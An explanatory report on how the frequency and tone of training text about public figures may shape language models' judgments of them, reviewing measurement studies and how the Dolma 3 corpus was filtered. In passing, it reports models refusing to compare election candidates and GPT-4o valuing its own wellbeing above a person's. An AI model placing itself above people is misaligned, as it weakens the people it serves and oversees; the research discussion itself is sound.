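# How the makeup of training data affects language models' judgments of prominent people

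## What it means for training text to shape a judgment of a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from a very large collection of existing text which pieces tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When people ask them about senators, scientists, chief executives and film stars, the answers often include opinions, such as that one person is an effective leader or that another is someone to be wary of. Developers write very few of those opinions themselves. Much of what a model can produce about a public figure comes from what journalists, biographers, encyclopedia editors and people on web forums wrote, and those writers cover some people more often and more favorably than others. The question is whether a model's judgment of a person depends on how often the text mentions that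 person or on how favorably it describes them.

### From a corpus to an assistant

The collection of training text is called the corpus. Developers assemble it from web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and lately also from text that other models generated. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team, describes six models whose data and code are all public. Four of them learned from the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

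Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats trillions of times. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document plausibly but has had no training as an assistant.

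The training procedure does not treat people specially. A model learns what usually accompanies a person's name because this helps it predict text about that person. If an executive's surname often comes shortly before "misled investors" in a corpus, each occurrence makes words about deceit a little more probable after that surname. The model uses the same internal numbers to answer a later question about the executive's honesty. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives a harmless example. In its training data, Chicago is the place that occurs most often with Barack Obama, and models tend to favor words that often occur with a name, however the sentence they have to complete is worded.

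Language models learn more from training text than which words appear together. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model needs something like a model of Obama to continue one of his speeches well. To continue a forum thread, it has to simulate the people arguing in it. So a base model has no single opinion of a senator. It can continue a fan page or a hostile column about the senator in the appropriate voice, depending on how the document begins.

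In post-training, developers train the base model on example answers and on preference ratings, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. Usually, a second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). Post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining taught the model to play. If they are right, a chatbot's opinion of a senator depends both on what the base model learned about the senator and on the kind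 of character that post-training selected and refined.

### Exposure and target sentiment

Exposure is the number of times a person's name and unambiguous aliases occur in the training corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts it this way, excluding aliases such as "us" for the United States, which would have matched every use of the pronoun. Surnames cause a similar problem for people, because some, such as "Cook" and "Bush", are also ordinary words. But news stories give the full name once and then use the surname or a pronoun, so a count strict enough to avoid false matches will miss much of the text about a person.

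Target sentiment is how favorable a passage is toward one named person, which exposure does not measure. It can differ sharply from the tone of the passage as a whole. Here is an invented news item as an example.

> The flood killed eleven people and left the valley without power for three weeks. Mayor Ilse Brandt slept at the shelter and had the pumps running by the second night. "She is a disgrace to this town," said Owen Pratt, who is running against her.

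The item is gloomy from its first verb, but the writer presents Brandt favorably by reporting what she did, without praising her. The only harsh words about her are Pratt's. A program that tallied pleasant and unpleasant words across the whole item would count the deaths, the power cut and the insult against the mayor.

Automatic systems have mistaken bad news for criticism of the people in it. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) observed that such systems usually gave negative scores to people who appeared in coverage of the 2008 financial crisis, including those who were trying to help. They proposed scoring only the sentiment directed at the target, regardless of whether the news was good or bad, and separating what the text expressly states from the author's intention and the reader's reaction. Human labelers need these instructions too. When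 labeling quotations from news articles, they agreed less than half the time at first, up to 60% of the time when told to score only the target, and 81% of the time under the final guidelines.

Anyone labeling text for sentiment must also decide how to treat quoted criticism. *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024) uses a rule that labels the critic neutral and the person criticized negative. By that rule, the last sentence of the flood story counts against Brandt, although the journalist doesn't criticize her. The rule is sensible for headlines, but applied to a whole corpus, it would give any politician whose opponents are often quoted criticizing them a lower average than the journalists' own descriptions would. A model can learn from the sentence both that "disgrace" goes with Brandt's name and that the word came from a rival.

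### Being known and being thought well of

The model's answers are also either fame judgments, about how well known someone is, or evaluative judgments, about how good, able, admirable or trustworthy someone is. Pollsters ask about the two separately. YouGov's *Phoebe Dynevor fame & popularity tracker*, a page about one actor, measures fame by whether respondents have heard of her and popularity by whether they like or dislike her. Fame and popularity can differ widely. In the summer of 2026, YouGov showed Donald Trump with 99% fame and 29% popularity among Americans, and Elon Musk with 98% and 33%.

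The word "popular" is confusing here because it can refer to either fame or merit. Mozafari and colleagues had models rate the "popularity" of people, places and products without asking about merit, so their results are best read as ratings of fame. An effect of exposure on those ratings would be neither surprising nor worrying, since being mentioned often in print is a large part of being well known. Nor would it show whether the model rates a frequently mentioned person any higher as a leader or a scientist. Models do separate fame from merit for commercial products. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that they name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one.

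### A toy model

A small formula illustrates how exposure and target sentiment might combine in an evaluative judgment. Nobody has derived it from the workings of a real model.

judgment = (n·v + a·v₀) / (n + a)

Judgments and sentiment both run from −1, wholly unfavorable, to +1, wholly favorable. Exposure is n, and the average target sentiment of the mentions is v. The default, v₀, is how the model would judge a similar person it had no text about, such as a generic governor or physicist. The default's weight, a, acts as a number of imaginary mentions with sentiment v₀, which are weighed against the real ones.

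Suppose a politician's coverage is mildly hostile (v = −0.4), the default is slightly favorable (v₀ = +0.1), and a = 100. With ten mentions, the judgment is (−4 + 10)/110, or about +0.05. With 10,000 mentions, it is (−4,000 + 10)/10,100, or about −0.40.

| Mentions (n) | Judgment |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.05 |
| 25 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | −0.35 |
| 10,000 | −0.40 |

Rearranging the formula makes the division of labor plainer:

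judgment = v₀ + [n / (n + a)] · (v − v₀)

Because the last factor is v − v₀, coverage warmer than the default raises the judgment and colder coverage lowers it. The judgment moves by a fraction n/(n + a) of that difference, which is half when n equals a and nearly all when n is many times larger than a. If the coverage matches the default exactly, the judgment stays the same regardless of how much coverage there is.

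An obscure person with brutal coverage, say ten mentions averaging −0.8, still scores +0.02, well above the famous politician whose coverage is only half as harsh. Once a name is common enough, further mentions make little difference. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 changes the politician's score by less than 0.01, so in this model a difference between two household names has to come from sentiment or from the default. A realistic range for n is 0 to 9,598, the number of mentions people had in the natural text behind one set of training experiments, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). With a at 100, scores across that range would run from the default almost to the average sentiment of the coverage. But the 100 is arbitrary, and a larger a would leave far more people near their default.

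Psychologists have used the same arithmetic to model how people form impressions of strangers. In the weighted-average model that Norman Anderson proposed in 1967, an impression combines the traits a judge hears about with the judge's initial impression. If w is the weight of one trait, setting a = (1 − w)/w turns Anderson's equation into the one above. Kaplan (1970), in *Forming impressions of personality*, tested the model on students who were disposed to describe other people either positively or negatively. The students rated strangers from lists of one to six adjectives, and longer lists produced more extreme ratings, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the gap between the two groups shrinks as adjectives are added, but Kaplan found no significant shrinkage overall. With favorable adjectives, the gap was 4.7 points on a 70-point scale for one adjective and 4.3 for six.

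Kaplan suspected that kind adjectives are partly redundant, so that a sixth adds little to what the first five already implied. This may also apply to a training corpus. A wire story that 300 websites reprint raises n by at least 300 but contains only one story's worth of information, and only experiments can show which number better predicts the effect on a model. Averaging also hides disagreement among writers. A person whom half the writers adore and half despise has the same v as a person whom every writer treats blandly, but a base model that can write in either side's voice may not judge the two alike.

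### The rival hypothesis

In the toy model, the frequency of mentions does not by itself raise or lower approval. A rival hypothesis is that more mentions raise approval whatever their content. This idea comes from research on people. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965) proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it. Part of the evidence was a correlation across 555 adjectives for describing people. The logarithm of an adjective's frequency in print correlated at 0.83 with ratings of how likeable a person described by it would be. The correlation does not show which causes which, and Zajonc conceded that people may grow many roses because they like them, or like roses because so many grow. The experiments are stronger evidence. Students who knew no Chinese looked at Chinese characters, some of them many times, and then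 guessed that the ones they had seen more often meant something better.

Zajonc found that the effect grew with the logarithm of frequency, so we can add the rival hypothesis to the toy model as an extra term, b·log₁₀(n + 1), with b above zero. If b were 0.05, the judgment of the politician with 10,000 hostile mentions would rise from −0.40 to about −0.20. Both hypotheses predict that judgments of people with warm coverage improve with exposure, so studying those people cannot distinguish the two. Studying people with heavy, unfavorable coverage can, because each further mention would lower the judgment or leave it unchanged if only sentiment mattered, but would raise it if the frequency effect were strong enough.

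Frequent mentions in training text could affect a language model in a way similar to how people get used to a face. When the answer to a question is a name, a name that occurs often in the corpus may start with a higher probability than a rare one, before merit has any influence. Christian and colleagues borrow the term "mere-exposure effect" for reward models' tendency to favor common words.

But the human evidence transfers poorly to public figures. The great majority of it concerns neutral and meaningless stimuli, as *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* notes, and few prominent people are neutral. *Headlines win elections* reports that for certain stimuli the effect reverses at around 30 presentations or more. When the repeated material takes a side, people tend to follow it, which fits the toy model better than its rival. In *Impact of Repeated Exposure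 to Polarized Health-Related News*, readers' opinions of dietary supplements improved after two weeks of favorable articles and worsened after two weeks of negative ones.

### Conduct in the world

A more basic difficulty in comparing coverage with judgments is that public figures' actions affect both. An executive who defrauds investors gets hostile coverage and also deserves a low rating for honesty. If a model gives that rating, its agreement with the tone of the coverage is not evidence that the coverage distorted its judgment. The trial will also have multiplied mentions of the executive, so n and v move together, and a study that measured only exposure could lead researchers to attribute the low rating to fame when the fraud caused it.

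Measuring sentiment more carefully does not remove the problem. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) found that news writers convey a view of a person largely by describing that person's actions, as the flood story did with the mayor and the pumps. The same sentence then both reports the conduct and carries the sentiment. A model that ignored tone and reasoned only from the reported facts would still judge people more favorably when their coverage was more favorable.

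If a model judged two people differently when their conduct was alike but their coverage was not, that would suggest distortion. Their coverage might differ because one of them works in a language with few web pages, or has an enemy who owns a newspaper. Such pairs are hard to find and even harder to agree on. The cleaner method is to retrain a model on an altered corpus and compare its answers before and after. The person's record stays the same, while the experimenter controls the training text about it.

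## How models judge named people, and how that is measured

To test whether altering a training corpus changes a model's judgment of a person, researchers need to measure that judgment numerically. Asking a chatbot what it thinks of a senator gives poor data because it may decline to answer, and its answer can depend on the wording of the question. Since 2024, researchers have tried several other approaches, including relabeling news sentences and making models choose between two people. Only some of these approaches measure something close to an evaluative judgment rather than something that merely resembles one.

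### Swapping the name in a sentence

The least direct method infers a model's opinion of a person without asking for it. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked models whether a sentence from the news was positive, neutral or negative toward the politician it named, then changed the name and asked again. One of their examples describes someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." The description is equally favorable whoever is named, so if the label changes with the name, the model must be drawing on what it associates with the name.

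The 450 sentences came from European news outlets, with 150 for each of the three labels. The researchers removed sentences that would become false if the name changed, such as one calling its subject the director of the International Monetary Fund, and wrote a male and a female version of the rest. They chose 1,319 politicians from those mentioned most often in a large news archive, spreading them across countries and political alignments from far left to far right. Seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen, labeled every combination in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

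To measure how much the labels for one sentence varied across the names, Elbouanani and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of names for which the model chose label k. A model's inconsistency in a given language is the average of H over all 450 sentences. H is 0 when all 1,319 names get the same label. With logarithms to base 2, H is about 0.47 when 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", and it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 when the names split evenly among the three labels. No model had an inconsistency of zero in any language.

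Entropy doesn't show who received the stray 10% of labels or whether the labels lean positive or negative. It would still be 0.47 if that 10% had been "negative". So the researchers also scored the labels as −1, 0 and +1 and averaged them by alignment and by person. Politicians of the left, center-left and center scored above average, and those of the right and far right scored below it. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and larger in the bigger model of each family than in the smaller one.

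Some of the most extreme individual scores were these:

| Person | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | −0.81 |
| Heinrich Himmler | −0.55 |
| Nick Griffin, former leader of the British National Party | −0.36 |
| Joseph Stalin | −0.34 |
| Marine Le Pen | −0.28 |
| Donald Trump | −0.23 |
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.12 |
| Fannie Lou Hamer, American civil rights activist | +0.12 |
| John F. Kennedy | +0.13 |
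| Giovanni Falcone, Italian anti-mafia judge | +0.14 |

Names lowered the scores far more than they raised them. The test has equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable sentences, so a perfect labeler would give every person a score of zero. If Hitler's score of −0.81 is a plain average of the labels, the models called at least 365 of the 450 sentences negative when his name was in them, including at least 215 that were neutral or favorable. Even Falcone's name rarely led the models to label an unfavorable sentence positive.

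The models were less clearly wrong about Hitler. A person who read a kind sentence about him in a European newspaper would suspect irony or assume the writer was quoting someone. A model that has learned who Hitler was may be interpreting the sentence the same way. The score therefore combines the model's judgment of him with its expectations about how people write about him. Hitler's conduct is also enough to explain a very low score, even if nothing about the corpus is unusual.

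In a control experiment, the researchers replaced every politician with an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country. Most of the differences between alignments disappeared, which suggests they came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. But invented women still scored slightly higher than invented men (+0.03 against −0.01), and many of the lowest-scoring invented names were non-Western, among which "Vladimir" appeared often. An invented name has no mentions in the corpus, so in the toy model these scores are defaults, and the default evidently varies with the sound of the name. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be ordinary error, since four of the models scored only 0.66 to 0.74 on a standard 0-to-1 accuracy measure in trials on the French sentences with their original names.

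### Describing first, rating afterwards

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, studied output closer to what chatbot users see than a label on someone else's sentence. They gave a model the request "Tell me about Edward Snowden", pasted its reply into a new conversation with the same model, and asked what the writer of that text probably thought of Snowden, on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude wrote that Snowden became famous for leaking classified information about surveillance and that this sparked a global debate, and then rated its own description "neutral".

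Buyl and colleagues selected people from Pantheon, a database of almost 89,000 notable people that draws on Wikipedia. They kept those who were born after 1850, had not died before 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They then ranked them by a popularity score, which rises with the number of Wikipedia editions that cover a person and with page views outside English, and falls if the views come in bursts. They kept all the social activists and diplomats in this group, but required a moderate score for politicians and soldiers and a higher one for judges, physicists, comedians and businesspeople. Just over half of the 3,991 people who remained were politicians or military figures, and Westerners, particularly Americans, were overrepresented.

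Nineteen models rated these people in whichever of the six languages they supported. Most of the models were 2024 versions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5, Russia's YandexGPT and Jais, an Arabic-oriented model from the United Arab Emirates. The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. One dimension accounted for 54.7% of the variation among the resulting profiles. It ran from profiles more favorable to progressive pluralists, mostly from prompts in English, French and Spanish, to profiles more favorable to conservative nationalists, mostly from prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The same model's position on this dimension could change with the prompt language.

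The developer's location also mattered. Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favorably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably, with some exceptions.

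Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people associated with inclusion and sustainability more favorably, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated people associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority more favorably. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. If a model's judgments depended only on what people have written in a given language, American models answering in English should have agreed. Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' choices also play a part. Those choices include which texts to train on, so the differences could still come from the training data.

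The second step is the weak point because the model rates its own description, with the person's name still in the text. Elbouanani and colleagues showed that a name can change the label a model gives to an otherwise identical sentence. A model might therefore describe a dictator blandly and still rate the description "negative" because of who the dictator is. The published differences are also relative, because the researchers subtracted the average for each tag and each language or region before comparing profiles. A model that is "more favorable" to nationalists in Russian may still rate them poorly, but it rates them better relative to other people than it does in other languages.

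### Approval surveys for world leaders

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) measured how models judge national leaders with 39 questions adapted from standard opinion surveys, such as those of the Pew Research Center and the Eurobarometer. The models were asked whether they approved of a leader's handling of the economy, whether the leader could get things done, whether thinking about the leader typically evoked fear, and whether things were going in the right direction. Eight models released in 2024 and early 2025 answered in English and Mandarin about the leaders of 197 countries.

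The answers had four steps and no neutral option. The researchers converted an answer x, from 1 to 4, into a score between −1 and +1:

s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

A leader's FavScore is the average over the 39 questions. The table shows each model's average FavScore for leaders of autocracies and democracies, as classified by the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems.

| Model | English: autocracies | English: democracies | Mandarin: autocracies | Mandarin: democracies |
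|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | +0.19 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | +0.28 | +0.31 |

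In English, every model preferred the leaders of democracies, by 0.14 to 0.24. One step on the answer scale is 0.67, so these gaps are modest, between a fifth and just over a third of a step. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasize that the gap is smaller in Mandarin. This is true for six of the eight models, but for Gemini and Grok the gap is very slightly larger.

All eight models scored authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six of them also scored democratic leaders higher. Ministral's average rose by 0.48 for authoritarian leaders and 0.34 for democratic ones. Some of the apparent favorability toward authoritarian leaders may therefore reflect a tendency to rate any leader more favorably in Mandarin. The researchers suggest that English training text emphasizes democratic ideas and that Mandarin text may follow official views more closely, but they did not test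 either explanation.

The score also combines answers that don't belong together, so an autocrat who is effective but feared can gain on one question what he loses on another. A leader's conduct partly determines the form of government, so a preference for democrats isn't necessarily a distortion. The researchers asked each question once per leader, model and language, and they treat the Claude and Grok figures with caution because those models often refused to answer.

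In a test closer to everyday use, the same models were asked to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the people they named were political figures, and another model classified 36% of those figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45% and 42%. The people named included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, though the same models' FavScores favored democratic leaders.

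Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the most likely reason is that models take "role model" to mean someone of historical importance. If so, the models answered an evaluative question by judging fame. In follow-up tests on three models, a definition of "role model" that stressed benefit to society reduced the number of authoritarian figures but did not eliminate them. Asking for a name may also favor names that appear often in print. And in a country that has almost always been an autocracy, most of the politicians people have written about will be autocrats.

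### Candidates' traits, and forecasts of the polls

Most studies test each model at only one point in time. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models, all of which predated July 2024, almost every day from July to November 2024. They combined 573 questions with 22 variations to make more than 12,000 prompts. Some variations added a line about the user, such as "I am a Democrat", and these additions affected every model's answers to some degree. Answers also drifted over the months and occasionally changed abruptly, sometimes with no announced update. A judgment recorded in July may therefore differ from the one users get in October, even if the model's name is the same.

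In one group of questions, models had to compare the candidates on a trait. The models most often associated Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and frequently linked Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". GPT models refused such comparisons most often and Gemini models least often, so a tally across all the models gives more weight to those that answered more often.

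Unexpectedly, the models rated Trump, Harris and Joe Biden about equally on "weak", despite the news coverage of Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had added an explicit safeguard on the topic. Timing may also have contributed, because a model released before July 2024 had learned little or nothing from coverage of the June 27 debate, which made Biden's age the main story of the campaign.

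In the same dataset, the researchers also asked models to predict what percentages of voters would tell an exit poll that their opinion of a candidate was favorable or unfavorable. The answers are predictions of public opinion, not the models' own ratings of the candidate. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared these predictions with five real polls. All nine model setups that gave usable numbers overestimated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and the predictions were too low compared with two of the polls and too high compared with the other three.

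Predicting high public approval for Harris does not show that a model likes her. The prediction is a claim about other people's opinions, so a poll can show whether it is right, but no poll can show that the model's own assessment of Harris is mistaken. A model could predict 60% approval for her and, if asked directly, call her a poor leader, just as a campaign worker who adores a candidate can expect her to lose badly. Parikh and colleagues make this distinction and suggest that the models may have reproduced the views of media outlets and online communities that are overrepresented in their training data, in which case they mistook those groups for the public.

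The forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. Cen and colleagues calculated the vote share implied by each model's predictions for other exit-poll questions, one question at a time, and found that the same model sometimes implied that Harris would win and sometimes that Trump would. Suppose, in a simplified two-candidate version with invented numbers, that a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 42% of all voters will give a certain answer. If w is Harris's share of the vote, then 60w + 20(1 − w) = 42, so w is 0.55 and the model has implicitly predicted a Harris victory.

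The models' average forecasts for Trump lay within about ten points of each other, while those for Harris varied much more. Parikh and colleagues conjecture that a decade of heavy coverage gave the models a stable estimate of Trump's standing, whereas they had to extrapolate for Harris. If so, more mentions made the models' estimates more alike but not more favorable. But this compares only two people, who differ in far more than the amount of coverage. The comparison also has a selection problem, because Claude 3 Haiku made the prediction for Trump but refused to make it for Harris.

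### Choosing between two people

A model asked to rate people can call almost everyone "positive", which reveals very little. A pairwise comparison makes it choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models two outcomes labeled A and B, such as receiving a kayak or a national carbon tax, and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter in either order. In these cases, GPT-4o usually picked A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked B. Averaging over both orders turned these habits into a 50–50 split.

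They turned the choices into utilities, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome. In their version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Software finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the choices. A close fit means that the choices are nearly consistent, with few cases in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Such loops became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of the sampled cases for the largest.

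The study uses named people in two ways, and only the second measures how a model judges them. In the first, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was Joe Biden, or another politician, and had it make choices as that person. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had almost identical preferences, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between Sanders and Trump was 0.13. These correlations compare the preferences that the model attributes to each politician.

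In the second, GPT-4o chose between outcomes that gave different amounts of wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life, to different individuals. For each individual, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the amount of wellbeing, and calculated how much wellbeing for one person GPT-4o treated as equal to a given amount for another. They report that the values they found were "anti-aligned with specific individuals". They name the individuals only in a chart and mostly discuss the finding that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

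Even for the people in that chart, the result is not quite an evaluative judgment, because someone can think a politician incompetent and still wish him good health. The phrase "implied state of the world" could also lead the model to consider what else would have to be true. News that a billionaire has gained ten healthy years might suggest a medical breakthrough, or a world in which billionaires get the best doctors. The researchers varied the wording and found stable preferences, but the variants they quote, such as "Which option do you prefer?", leave the model just as free to speculate.

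Mazeika and colleagues argue that these value systems "go beyond simply parroting training biases". They also hypothesize that pretraining data explains why large models have similar preferences. The two positions are compatible, because the first is mainly about how consistent the preferences are and the second is about where they came from. For judgments of people, though, consistency is weak evidence against imitation. If a model gave every public figure the score that the toy model predicts from coverage alone, all its preferences would come from the corpus. Its choices would still contain no loops, because comparing numbers never produces one.

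A newer project, *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), focuses on prominent people in technology, politics, media and AI. It compares them using models that include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center for AI Safety, the research organization that publishes the dashboard, lists four questions about each pair of people: which person the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, whom it trusts more to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. The trust question is closest to an evaluative judgment as defined here.

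The scoring resembles the Elo system in chess. If A's score exceeds B's by d points, the model should choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Because the final choice is a letter, common names have less of a built-in advantage than they do when a model has to write the name itself. The scores are relative, so a model that rated everyone on the list as untrustworthy would still rank someone first. Refusals aren't counted, so a person's score rests on fewer comparisons if the model often refuses to answer questions about them. The Center asked each question once in each order and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rankings reflect quick answers.

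### How far the instruments agree

Most of the tests of political judgment in English suggest that models lean left. The models in the name-swapping study favored the left and center over the right, and those in the election study described Harris with kinder adjectives than Trump. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models had similar policy preferences, which they consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning tendency. The gap between Gemini and Grok shows that the tendency is not uniform.

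Some findings about language also agree. Political differences were smaller in Chinese when Elbouanani and colleagues swapped names, and most models showed a smaller gap between democrats and autocrats in Mandarin. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's preferences correlated strongly across seven languages. But their examples of outcomes are kayaks, sums of money and changes of policy, so the correlation may not hold for opinions of people, since what is written about them can differ greatly between languages.

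It is harder to say whether the instruments would rank the same people in the same order, because their lists overlap only in part and researchers have rarely applied two instruments to the same list. The election dataset comes closest, with both trait comparisons and forecasts, but it covers only three candidates. Most of the models are also out of date, and only the dashboard includes any newer than the first half of 2025.

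None of these studies identifies a cause. Buyl and colleagues write that they did not try to, because developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Elbouanani and colleagues think biased training data may be responsible, but they had no access to the data. They counted how often news articles mentioned each politician, but used the counts only to choose the most prominent ones. Buyl and colleagues also filtered for fame.

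That choice makes it hard to see the effect of exposure. If extra mentions matter little for names that are already common, as in the toy model, a study of household names would find almost no relationship between frequency and the model's judgments, even if frequency mattered a great deal for less famous people. The 197 leaders are a better sample because they range from American presidents to the prime ministers of small island states. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grouped them by type of regime and did not compare their scores with how often, or how favorably, the training text mentions them.

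## Which websites supply the text about prominent people

Most developers do not disclose which web pages are in their training corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute built Dolma 3, the corpus for its Olmo 3 models, in enough detail to follow a page about a senator or an actor through each step. The main pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens.

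| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX format | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

The first row includes all news articles, forum threads, fan sites and blogs, so readers can't tell from the published shares how much of Dolma 3 is news.

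Wikipedia's share looks negligible mainly because the rest of the training data is so large. *Olmo 3* reports 2.5 billion Wikipedia tokens. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a study of small models, uses a much smaller mix with 3.6 billion Wikipedia tokens, which make up 6.0% of the total. News makes up another 8.8% and Reddit 11.9%.

### From a web page to a training document

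The first row of the table comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose software has been visiting web pages and storing copies since 2008. The archive had passed 9.5 petabytes by the time the Mozilla Foundation (2024) studied it, but Common Crawl's main engineer told the foundation that the portion of the web it holds is "very, very small". Publishers can also ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary.

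The Allen Institute started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then discarded 85% of them, removing spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language detector did not recognize as English. The language rule probably matters most for public figures. Almost everything Hungarians have written about a Hungarian minister disappears, while foreign correspondents' articles stay. The minister's exposure falls, and the average sentiment of the remaining text reflects opinion abroad, which may be kinder or harsher than opinion at home.

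Software then deleted exact copies, which were 67% of the remaining pages, followed by near copies and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 English words). This reduces a wire story reprinted on 300 websites to one or a few copies. When versions differed slightly, the software kept the most recently crawled one, so a corrected story can replace the original accusation.

Deduplication of this kind doesn't remove short quotations. "She is a disgrace to this town," the rival's remark about the mayor in the flood story, is far shorter than 500 bytes. If 300 reporters each quote it in their own story, all 300 copies stay in the corpus. Deduplication should therefore reduce the influence of syndicated articles about a person much more than the influence of nicknames, slogans and insults.

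The institute then scored pages for quality with a classifier, a program that learns to sort text from examples. The good examples were chatbot conversations, synthetic instructions, and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. Such a classifier may well score a calm account of a senator's career higher than a rant about the senator, though *Olmo 3* evaluates the filtering by benchmark scores, not by its effect on text about people.

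Other quality filters have clearly favored some kinds of writers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favored schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). *AboutMe* (2024) compared several filters and found that those trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to gave news sites high scores. Nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages on the same topic. A filter could therefore remove a company website's flattering biography of its chief executive but keep a blogger's complaint about the same person.

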